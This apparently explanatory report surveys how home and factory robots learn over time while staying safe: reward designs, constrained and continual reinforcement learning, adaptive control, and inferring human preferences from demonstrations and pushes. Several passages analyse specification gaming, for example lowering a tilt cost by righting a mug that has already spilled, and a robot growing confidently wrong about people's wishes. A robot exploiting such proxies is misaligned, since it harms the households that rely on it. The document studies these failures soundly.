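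Both systems, however, always reward speed. RECAP subtracts a point for every step. LWD multiplies the value of a later success by 0.9999 per step, a much gentler version of the discount that Thrun used with Xavier. At 30 commands a second, a success three minutes away is worth about 0.58 at the start of the attempt, and one five minutes away about 0.41. Both systems got faster, and LWD took almost 24 seconds off the average long task. Some of this is harmless, since a robot that hesitates less finishes earlier. But a faster arm also hits harder, and neither reward penalizes harder impacts. When Amin and colleagues pushed a trained policy further towards high-advantage actions, strong settings could similarly make its movements overly aggressive, so they kept to moderate ones.

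Human supervision fills part of the gap, but the way LWD records it creates a new one. Suppose a robot swings a kettle towards a bystander's arm, and the operator takes over, steers the kettle away and finishes making the tea. Wang and colleagues label a successful attempt 1 whether or not a human helped. The learner passes credit for the success back to earlier steps, including the swing. If rescues like this are common, the robot may learn that such moments usually turn out fine. In RECAP, a rescued attempt that a rater accepts as a success would lose points only for the delay. Neither paper tests how much this matters in practice.

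*ROVE* (2026), a later system from the Chinese company XPENG Robotics, shows one way to close the gap, although its designers had a different purpose. It trains a humanoid with dexterous hands, which is hard for people to steer. When operators take over, they often hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to match the robot's posture. ROVE therefore treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad actions. Its reward includes a penalty of 500 points when the operator begins to make real progress, which marks everything before that moment, including the robot's own mistake, as leading to a failure. In one comparison, applying the penalty at the start of the takeover instead reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent, because the operator's fumbling then counted as part of the recovery.

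Over three rounds, ROVE raised success at erasing a whiteboard from 45 to 80 per cent, and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent. These figures are rough, because each policy had only 20 whiteboard trials or 30 toaster trials. HG-DAgger did worse on this humanoid than a policy trained only on demonstrations, because the robot copied its operators' hesitation, although it had helped overall on AGIBOT's simpler grippers. Whether people correct robots well, as RECAP assumes, seems to depend heavily on the robot and on who is steering it.

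Even so, other teams are adopting the basic reward. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the company GigaAI, takes its reward directly from RECAP. It adds a network that predicts what the cameras will see next, and reports gains of about 30 per cent over RECAP on tasks involving laundry, boxes and espresso.

The robots may still have been safe, since a safety constraint can sit outside the reward, as Xavier's obstacle routine did, and trained operators stood ready to step in. But the LWD and RECAP papers report success and speed, not how often a robot hit something or nearly did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety". *ROVE* leaves the safety of interventions on robots that walk while handling objects to future work.

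Counting accidents would have helped, but these experiments are too short to show that accidents are rare. The eight-hour run that Wang and colleagues timed included 1,604 attempts. Even if none of them had hurt anyone, the rule of thumb for injury-free tests would support only a claim of fewer than one injury in about 530 attempts. That claim would apply to the series of policies used, not to any single one, because the policy changed during the run.

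### Robots on sale in 2026

1X makes the clearest commercial promise of robot learning in the home. It sells a soft-bodied humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, and that human operators would at first control it part of the time.

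SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO is meant to do simple chores on its own. For anything it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The company says each session improves NEO's base model, so the robot should need less help with a similar job next time. This combines fleet learning with direct teaching, though the teacher is usually a stranger to the owner.

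How well it will work is uncertain. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water, spent two minutes folding one garment and almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it throughout, so the trial did not test what NEO had learned. But it suggests that the demonstrations NEO learns from may be clumsy, and *ROVE*'s results show what can happen when a robot imitates clumsy demonstrations. Owners can also steer NEO themselves, probably with less skill than professionals. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their force but still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores.

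BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's staff see through the robot's cameras and hear through its microphones during a session. The owner has to schedule the session and give the operator access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters left on a table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

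Sharing data is optional, and 1X says the robot works without it. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes, because the company can't improve the robot otherwise. BGR adds that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids, has similarly told customers that people will have to operate its robots remotely for most tasks to train them.

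1X's decision not to let NEO cook at first bears directly on safety. The blanket ban is crude, but it doesn't depend on anything the robot has learned, and it keeps NEO away from knives and hot oil while it is inexperienced.

In a February 2026 post called *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence quotes a partner whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. The partner reported significant gains in speed and reliability with each new generation of the company's model, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. Those gains came from new central models, so they don't show that the packing robots learned from their own work. Amin and colleagues write that π0.6 also had a larger network than its predecessor and training data from additional kinds of robot, either of which could explain the gain.

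The best-documented case of learning at a workplace is still the box assembly in the RECAP paper. Amin and colleagues used three robots in the factory where the boxes were needed, collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round, and measured the policy before and after training. A comparable result for a household robot would require testing it on the same chore in the same homes before and after an update, and recording what it broke.

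## What would it mean to stay safe while learning?

The rewards used to train the espresso and restocking robots had no separate limit on harm. Researchers usually add one by modeling the robot's task as a constrained Markov decision process, which scores success and harm separately.

### One task, one limit

An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states a robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost function, which gives a number for the harm or risk of each action, and a limit d. Training then looks for the policy π that will

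maximise V(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where V(π) is the policy's average total reward over a chore and C(π) is its average total cost. If every bump into a person costs 1, the limit is 0.01 and the chore is clearing the table after dinner, the robot should clear it as quickly and completely as it can while bumping into someone no more than once in 100 evenings on average.

A penalty in the reward lets the robot make up for harm with other gains. If a bump loses 20 points and rushing gains 30, the robot rushes. With a separate limit on harm, no amount of extra speed makes up for exceeding it.

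The weakness is that the limit applies only on average. A robot that bumps someone once every 100 evenings meets it, and so does one that behaves perfectly for 999 evenings and hits people ten times on the next. One of the most popular versions, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), also gives later costs less weight, as it does later rewards. That may be sensible for rewards, but a burn is just as serious if it happens later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a collision 30 seconds into a chore counts for about 5 per cent of one at the start.

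### Limits on every earlier task

A lifelong learner has to meet such limits on a growing list of tasks. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give a formal definition of what this requires. They use "task" for a set of conditions as well as a job, so a new dishwasher or a damaged joint can also create a new task. Each task has its own rewards, costs and limits. While the robot is learning the current task, it should find the policy π that earns the most reward on it, subject to two conditions:

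- V(π) ≥ V(π\*) − ε on every earlier task, where π\* is the best policy the robot had when it learned that task and ε is a set tolerance.
- C(π) ≤ d on the current task and every earlier one, for each kind of harm that has a limit.

Suppose the family's robot scored 80 points at handling wine glasses last year and is now learning to wash saucepans, with ε set to 5. It should wash the saucepans as well as it can while still scoring at least 75 on the glasses. It must also keep bumps, spills and breakages within their limits on saucepans, glasses and every chore it learned earlier.

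The tolerance applies only to performance. The robot may become slightly slower with glasses, but it may not exceed a safety limit at all. However, a robot that used to stay far below a limit can become more dangerous, up to that limit, and still satisfy the definition.

After 200 tasks with three kinds of harm each, the definition imposes 199 conditions on performance and 600 on harm. Some are hard to check. For example, a family that has thrown out its old dishwasher can no longer test whether the robot would load it safely, so a manufacturer would need a simulation or recordings of the old kitchen. The definition also doesn't cover tasks the robot hasn't encountered yet, such as serving dinner to a guest in a wheelchair.

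### What the formulas leave to the designer

Coursey and colleagues use soft limits, which need to hold only on average. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes two stricter levels. A probabilistic limit must hold with at least a set probability at each moment, and a hard limit must always hold. Designers often mix the levels, for example by putting a hard limit on a motor's power and a soft one on where the arm may go.

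A robot that is very likely to be safe at each step can still be likely to fail over many steps. If it stays within its safety limit with 99.9 per cent probability at each step and takes ten steps a second, the chance of at least one violation in a minute is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰), assuming the steps are independent. A designer can instead limit the chance of any violation during the whole chore, but Wachi and colleagues describe that problem as quite challenging to solve directly, and most researchers approximate it.

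A family would probably want a hard limit on spilling boiling water near a child. But Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. If a guarantee depends on nobody in the kitchen moving faster than walking pace, it no longer holds when a toddler runs. Coursey and colleagues note that under hard limits a robot could never be allowed to forget safety-critical behaviour, and they leave how to ensure this as an open problem.

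A soft limit can also produce a hard limit at each moment. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) starts with a total risk budget, subtracts what the robot has used and spreads the rest over the remaining time. If an evening's budget is 10 units of risk and the robot has used 4 with an hour to go, it may use at most 0.1 in the next minute. This prevents it from using all of the remaining 6 units in that minute. The method works only if the program estimates risk correctly and the robot always has some action within the limit.

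Designers also have to decide whether the limits apply during practice. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that common reinforcement-learning algorithms look for the best final policy without considering how the robot performs while learning it. Even if engineers include safety in the algorithm's objective, the robot may act unsafely during learning. This hurts nobody in a simulator, where researchers developed much of reinforcement learning. But a lifelong learner never reaches a final policy, so limits that don't apply during practice could end up never applying.

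Coursey and colleagues assume that changes are abrupt and that the robot is told when one happens. A new dishwasher fits this assumption, but a slowly wearing elbow doesn't, because the change is gradual. They expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but easier to cope with, since they require less adaptation. This seems right for folding towels, but it is less convincing when the robot works close to a limit, where losing three degrees of movement can be enough to drive a plate into the shelf.

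Even when a robot notices a change, it needs time to adapt, and people can get hurt in the meantime. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes forecasting how much conditions are about to shift and comparing that with the shifts the robot recovered from quickly enough in training. If the forecast shift is too large, the program tightens the safety limits in advance. In a simulated motorway merge, this mainly reduced the violations that occurred shortly after traffic conditions changed. It would help less with changes that come without warning, such as a child running into the kitchen.

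Finally, somebody has to write the cost function. In one of Coursey and colleagues' simulated tests, an arm has to close a drawer without spilling a mug of coffee that is in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. Tilt is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as a spill. If the mug falls over, the arm can lower the cost by standing it up again, even though the coffee has already spilled. In a home, the same cost function would penalise a robot for putting a mug upside down in the dishwasher.

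Wachi and colleagues see promise in constraints written in everyday language. A family could then tell the robot not to spill the coffee. The robot would still need a way to judge what counts as a spill, and that judgement could be wrong.

### Three ways to fail

A learning robot can be unsafe in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It can cause harm while practising, lose a safe habit after an update, or keep following a limit that no longer matches what people want.

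Suppose the robot knocks the grandmother off balance while carrying a tray. If it was trying out a new route around the table, the harm came from practice. If last month's version would have stopped for her, an update has damaged a safe habit. If the robot stayed 30 centimetres from her body, as its limit required, but hit the walking frame she has used since spring, the limit was out of date.

No one has found a way to fully prevent harm while a robot learns. Vernade and colleagues consider it an open problem to design exploration that is stable, safe and efficient at the same time. One partial solution is a safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions even when the policy chooses them.

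The conditions on earlier tasks are meant to prevent the loss of a safe habit. That loss can happen even when nobody changes the limit. In simulation, Coursey and colleagues saw violations jump as soon as a new task began, although the rule about the mug had not changed.

Their definition does less to address outdated limits. The group's earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), assumed one fixed safety constraint but noted that the meaning of safety may change from task to task. The 2026 definition allows for this by giving each task its own costs and limits. It doesn't specify who should notice that a limit is out of date, and it still requires the robot to meet the old limits on old tasks. A family that wants the robot to keep its distance from the walking frame during every chore would have to revise the limits for each one.

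In the paper on adaptive constraints, Tomashevskiy suggests keeping the general goal fixed, such as avoiding collisions, and letting the numerical limits change with the conditions. For example, a car would leave a longer gap in dense traffic. This could work for the walking frame if the robot recognises it as a reason to leave more room. It doesn't help when the goal itself has changed, for instance because the grandmother now wants the robot close enough to lean on.

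The remedies can also work against one another. Protecting old behaviour from new training helps the robot keep its safe habits, but it also protects outdated ones. Restricting practice prevents accidents today, but the robot takes longer to relearn its grip after a technician replaces the gripper.

### Ten years of weekly updates

Small risks add up over a robot's working life. Suppose a robot receives an update every week, and each update has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault. (The figure is invented, since nobody has published a real one for household robots.) Over ten years, the robot receives 520 updates. The chance that none of them introduces a serious fault is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 41 per cent.

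To bring that below 1 per cent, the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 52,000 per update. A record of 520 updates without a fault would not come close to demonstrating this. By the rule of thumb for injury-free tests, it supports only a claim of fewer than one fault in about 170 updates.

Real updates aren't independent, and this can change the result in either direction. A flaw in the training program may make many updates faulty for the same robots. Suppose each update has a 1 per cent risk of being faulty for one family in ten, and no risk for the rest. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of families ever get a faulty update, and those families get about five each.

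Updates that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. If each weekly update makes the robot grip glasses 0.5 per cent harder, a test against the previous week's version will probably miss the difference, but after a year the grip is 30 per cent tighter. The definition by Coursey and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the robot with the policy it had when it learned the task and with a fixed limit on cost.

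Detecting faults before installation lowers the 41 per cent chance that a family gets at least one faulty update over ten years. If tests catch nine faults in ten, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, shortens the time a family lives with a faulty update but doesn't prevent it from arriving. Suppose a faulty version has a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone on any given day. If families take 90 days to notice and roll back, the chance of at least one injury in ten years is about 27 per cent. If they take two days, it is about 1 per cent.

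Detecting faults quickly may matter as much as training carefully, but rollback, which restores an earlier policy, has limits. Last month's policy may not suit the gripper that a technician fitted last week. An injury may also be the first sign of a fault, in which case rollback can only prevent further injuries.

### What adaptive control can guarantee

Since the 1950s, control engineers have been building machines that adjust themselves during operation. Their field, adaptive control, offers a mathematical proof that the machine will remain stable while it adapts, which most learned policies lack.

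Early versions had no such proof. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes a 1958 rule that kept changing a controller's settings in whichever direction reduced the current error. Engineers soon realised that this could make a machine unstable, especially if there was a delay between measuring the error and correcting it.

In 1967, an X-15 experimental rocket plane with a self-adaptive control system crashed, killing its pilot. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the trouble began with an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, and the control system contributed to the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes how the field then turned towards designs that engineers could prove stable.

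In the best-known kind, model-reference adaptive control, engineers first write a reference model, an equation for how a joint should respond to commands. A program repeatedly compares the real joint with this model and adjusts a few settings to reduce the difference. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated joint whose motion follows

acceleration = u − 2ζω × speed − ω² × angle,

where u is the motor's push, ζ measures friction and ω, which is 1 here, sets how strongly the joint springs back. At first ζ is 10, so friction slows the joint by 20 times its speed. Partway through, ζ drops to 0.1, and friction slows it by only 0.2 times its speed. The reference model calls for 20 throughout, so the motor ideally has to supply the missing 19.8 by pushing against the movement. Nobody tells the program that the friction has changed. It finds a correction from the error, and the joint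 goes on following its commands closely.

The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like stored energy. It is zero when the joint moves exactly as it should and the settings are ideal, and positive otherwise. Engineers choose the adjustment rule so that this number can't grow. The joint's movements therefore stay within bounds and the error shrinks towards zero, even if the settings never reach their ideal values.

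The guarantee holds only if engineers know the form of the equations, though not the numbers in them, and some combination of settings can make the real joint behave like the reference model. Contact with the world, which a robot scrubbing saucepans makes all day, can easily violate these conditions. Vernade and colleagues placed an adaptive controller beneath a trained policy that made a simulated two-legged machine run. The policy chose the joint angles, and the controller made the joints follow them. When the researchers halved the friction in the joints, the policy alone did far worse, but the adaptive controller restored its performance. However, the sudden forces from the feet hitting the ground didn't fit the reference model, so the researchers had to measure the error differently, and the guarantee no longer held.

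Stability also does not guarantee safety. An arm can follow its commanded path perfectly and still hit someone standing in the way.

Adaptive control usually keeps no memory of earlier conditions either. Brunke and colleagues note that it tends to "overfit" to the latest observations. A controller that has adapted to a full saucepan has to adapt again when the gripper is empty, and again when it lifts the next saucepan. This may take only moments because the controller has few settings to adjust, whereas a neural network that has forgotten how to hold a glass may need many new attempts to relearn it.

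Some controllers do store models or data for reuse. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a design that picks whichever of several models prepared in advance best matches the current behaviour, then refines it. *MRAC with Memory for Switched Linear Systems* (Patel, Basu Roy and Bhasin, 2023) presents a controller that stores what it learned in each condition and reuses it when that condition returns. The paper includes a proof of stability for machines whose behaviour switches between sets of linear equations. For robots that repeat the same route, *Learn Fast, Forget Slow* (2018) combines a simple model that adapts quickly with data from earlier trips in similar conditions.

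These controllers store what they learn about how a machine moves, for example on wet ground. The policy that gives the commands determines whether the household robot slows down near the grandmother, and the controllers' stability proofs don't cover that policy.

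## How can a robot learn what people want?

Even if a robot follows its commands exactly, those commands must serve what people want, and people can seldom write all of that down as a reward function. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward from what people do, such as the route they take when carrying a cup of tea, a first attempt at writing a reward, or a push on the robot's arm. These methods work in small experiments where engineers listed the possible wishes beforehand. If the list leaves out the real wish, the robot can become increasingly confident in a wrong answer.

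### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) traces inverse reinforcement learning to work by Stuart Russell in 1998.

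Suppose the grandmother always carries her tea around the living-room carpet. The direct route is 5 metres long and hers is 8. If each metre carries a penalty of 1 point and crossing the carpet adds c points, the direct route has a total penalty of 5 + c and the longer one has 8. Her choice makes sense only if c is at least 3. A robot that learns this can carry cups around carpets in rooms where it has never watched her, whereas copying her movements would teach it only one path through one room.

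However, her route fits c = 3 and c = 300 equally well. It also fits a different reward, in which she doesn't mind the carpet but likes to pass the window. She may also take the long way out of habit, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, according to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018).

### Person and robot as a team

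The grandmother in this example isn't trying to teach the robot anything. Hadfield-Menell and others made teaching part of the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, such as how much the carpet matters, which only the person knows. Both players know the possible values of θ and how likely each was at the start. In each round, both act, the world changes, and they receive the reward.

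The robot and the person share a reward that depends on what the person wants. The robot gets no reward for learning itself, but it has to learn what she wants in order to score well. She has a reason to teach it, because a better-informed robot brings more reward to both. She may even accept a worse result for a moment if it gives the robot more information, as when the grandmother walks an exaggerated curve around the carpet. The robot can also help without copying the person. If the father is loading the washing machine, the robot helps more by looking for the missing sock.

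The difficulty is that each player's best move depends on what the other thinks. The robot estimates the person's wishes, she estimates the robot's estimate, and so on without end. Fisac and colleagues cut this regress short with two ideas from psychology. The first is that people choose well, but not perfectly. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(βQ),

where Q is how well the team can expect to do after that action and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If β is 1 and one of two actions is 2 points better, she picks it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If β is 0, she might as well toss a coin.

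The second idea is that Q includes how her action changes the robot's estimate, and the robot takes this into account. Fisac and colleagues call such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic. The robot is like a listener who asks why a speaker chose particular words.

In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot expects her to want salad. Only the robot can purée the tomatoes, so the pair fail unless it changes its estimate of what she wants. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad would have added it, partly to let the robot know, so a pragmatic robot treats the wait as evidence for soup. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. The wait isn't enough to change that robot's estimate, and the pair never finish the soup.

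With four possible recipes and β set to 5, the pragmatic pair cook the right one 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the ordinary method. With β at 1, the figures are 29 and 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from picking a recipe at random. Fisac and colleagues calculated these figures using a simulated person who behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which real people may not do.

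According to the survey, people may not teach a robot optimally, because that requires thinking about how it learns as well as about the chore, and simply doing the chore well may be easier. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching, it does better if it takes a teacher literally than if it expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching. An engineer who isn't sure how a family will behave therefore has some reason to build a robot that takes people literally. Conventions can also differ. Fisac and colleagues point out that a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either works if the person and the robot both expect it.

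Finding a solution also takes a lot of computation. The original method had to consider every rule that assigns the person an action for each possible wish. With 4 actions and 10 wishes, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows her own wish to cut the work by an exponential factor. It also drops the assumption that she is perfectly rational. The new method could solve larger problems, and the best behaviour it calculated for the person again included teaching.

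### A written reward as a clue

The reward functions that engineers write contain information even when they are incomplete. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this method assumes designers tend to choose a reward that produces truly good behaviour in the environment where they tried it.

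Suppose an engineer tests a robot in a tiled kitchen and gives it 10 points for each cup it delivers and −1 for each metre it travels. The family's home has a white carpet, and crossing it with a dripping cup saves 6 metres. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the carpet and saves 6 points. With inverse reward design, the robot considers what reward the engineer might have written after testing in a carpeted room. The penalty for dripping on the carpet might have been 0, 5 or 50 points. All three penalties lead to the same behaviour on tiles, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which is right. If it considers them equally likely, the average penalty for crossing is about 18 points, so the detour is better because it loses only 6.

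*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tests its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of different terrains. In one version, the written reward gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but didn't cover lava. A robot that took this reward literally did worse than one using inverse reward design, partly because it could mistake lava for the target. The robot using inverse reward design could plan cautiously and avoid terrain that the reward didn't cover.

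In a home, this caution is a drawback because a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid a harmless new rug. More evidence about the true reward would help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards into one estimate of the true reward. The method assumes that the written rewards are independent of each other given the true reward. This may be optimistic, since a designer who forgets about carpets in one house could easily forget them in the next.

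### What a push on the arm can teach

When a robot gets a chore nearly right, pushing its arm is often the quickest way to correct it. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it gives way when somebody pushes and returns when they let go. If the robot carries a mug too high, the person has to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

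Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as information about the reward. Their robot scores a path by its features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height or its distance from a laptop. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. When somebody pushes, the program goes through four steps:

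1. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wanted.
2. It compares the features of the two paths.
3. It adjusts the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path), where α sets how fast the robot learns.
4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Suppose height starts with a weight of 0. The planned path has a height value of 0.8, the bent path has a height value of 0.5, and α is 1. The new weight is −0.3. Height now lowers a path's score, so the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip without the person having to push it again.

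Bajcsy and colleagues tested a learning robot with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup along a 15-second path, starting each time with a wrong objective. It tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control, for 120 attempts in all.

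People used less total force on the learning robot and pushed it for less time, and its paths came closer to the right ones. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In a survey scored from 1 to 7, where higher is better, the average rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood people's wishes, from 1.25 to 5.1 for how little effort it required, and from 1.8 to 4.8 for collaboration.

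However, the learning robot was no easier to predict. People rated it 4.7 for how easily they could anticipate its response, compared with 4.9 for impedance control. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". Predictability matters for safety because people standing next to a robot arm need to know where it will go.

The researchers chose the objectives themselves and showed participants the path to aim for. The study therefore tests whether people can convey a given objective by pushing the robot, but not whether the robot can work out participants' own preferences.

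When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the push often changes more than they intended. Somebody who presses a cup towards the table may also tilt it, and the program then adjusts the weight it gives to tilt. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In simulation, a clumsy person then had to correct the robot in 3.6 time steps on average, compared with 5.2 when every push changed all the weights.

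They then tested the remedy with twelve people. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, it did better on angle but worse on height. In both cases it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, though people spent about as much time and force on it as before.

### When the real reason isn't on the list

Bajcsy and colleagues store only one best estimate of the weights, because updating a full set of probabilities takes too long during a movement. Probabilities show more clearly what a push does, though. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: "keep the cup low" and "height does not matter". If the person wants the cup low and a downward push is 2 points better than an upward one, it has a probability of 0.88, by the same choice rule as before. If height doesn't matter, up and down are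 equally likely, at 0.5 each. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the push, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

The probability the robot assigns to "keep the cup low" rises from 0.5 to 0.64 after one push, to 0.76 after two, and to 0.94 after five.

Suppose the mother pushes the arm down because it blocks her view of the toddler. Neither hypothesis includes this reason, but the calculation is the same, and after five pushes the robot is 94 per cent sure that she wants cups carried low. It may then carry hot tea at a height the toddler can reach.

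More evidence of the same kind makes this worse, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. An odd sideways push might have a probability of 0.02 under the first hypothesis and 0.01 under the second. Neither hypothesis explains the push, yet it raises the robot's belief in the first from 0.5 to 0.67, more than an ordinary downward push does.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu and others had the robot check whether any of its hypotheses about what a person wants fits her behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Engineers usually fix β, the measure of how reliably people choose, in advance, but this method has the robot estimate it from what people do. If a person's behaviour looks almost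 random under every hypothesis, she probably cares about something the robot has no feature for.

For pushes, the program compares the actual push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of independent directions in which a push can act, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Suppose a person pushes mostly sideways with a force of 5, and the cup also sinks a little. A straight downward push of 2 would have lowered it as much, so the difference in brackets is 25 − 4 = 21. If she had pushed almost straight down with a force of 2.2, the difference would have been 0.84 and β 25 times higher. When β is low, the program decides that the push was probably about something else and hardly changes the weights.

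In the first set of tests, twelve people guided an arm holding a coffee cup. When they kept it away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, the robot inferred the right answer with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, its confidence was correctly low for every hypothesis. Twelve other people then corrected the robot with single pushes. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature. Pushes about unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend to teach it.

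The method fails when the real reason and a listed one lead to the same movement. From a different starting position, some of the people who were protecting their clothes from the coffee also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The mother's push would cause the same error, because pushing straight down is also the most efficient way to lower a cup. The method can also make the opposite mistake. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the formula predicted that they would lower it immediately, so a single good demonstration looked noisy. Combining all twelve demonstrations gave the right answer.

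Detection alone also isn't enough for the robot to learn what the person wanted. The robot needs a new feature. A person could supply one by guiding the arm from a position that blocks the mother's view to one that doesn't, while a program learns a measure that decreases along the path. Bobu and others later developed this kind of teaching. It can work only if the robot's sensors register what matters, so a robot that can't tell where the mother is looking can't learn this feature. Bobu and colleagues also want robots to show people what they have learned, so that somebody can notice a misunderstanding before it affects another chore.

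### From short lists to large models

The experiments with cups used two or three features that engineers had defined. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have no such list, and engineers still train most of them mainly to imitate movements or predict actions, according to *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for VLAs. A robot trained by imitation learns what people want only as far as the demonstrations show it.

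Robots can also learn what people want through preference learning, in which a person watches two recordings of the same chore and picks the better one. A separate network gives each recording a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. The prediction usually follows the choice rule again, so if one recording scores 2 points more than the other, the network predicts that people will prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Further training then makes the VLA more likely to behave in ways that score well. Comparing recordings is often easier than demonstrating a chore, especially with a robot hand that people find hard to steer. The quality ratings behind the success labels in RECAP, Physical Intelligence's training method, are a related form of human judgement.

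However, a choice between two recordings doesn't include the reason for it. If the mother prefers the one in which the robot carried the tea low, the network may attribute her choice to the height of the cup, the speed of the arm or the clear view of her child. A large network can represent the real reason, which a list of two features can't, but it can also represent many wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues expect gaps in a robot's understanding to become harder to detect as its range of hypotheses grows, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single piece of feedback. Revealing the mistake would take a lot of varied feedback.

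Large language models can help a robot narrow down what people might want. Their training text contains a great deal about what people consider sensible at home, such as keeping hot tea away from toddlers. A robot that uses such a model may therefore avoid a danger even if no engineer or family member taught it to.

Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a system that uses real-world data to write robot constitutions, which are sets of rules in plain language. The robot rejects actions that break these rules. The best generated constitution reached an alignment rate of 84.3 per cent on the company's ASIMOV benchmark, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, defines alignment as the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's. By that definition,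 a rate of 84.3 per cent means that about one judgement in six differs from people's.

Such rules can also apply in any home, as with one that keeps knives away from children, but the robot still has to learn individual preferences from the people it serves. A grandmother may want her pills on the bedside table, within reach, and that preference may conflict with a general rule about keeping medicines away from children.

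### Tests of physical-safety judgement

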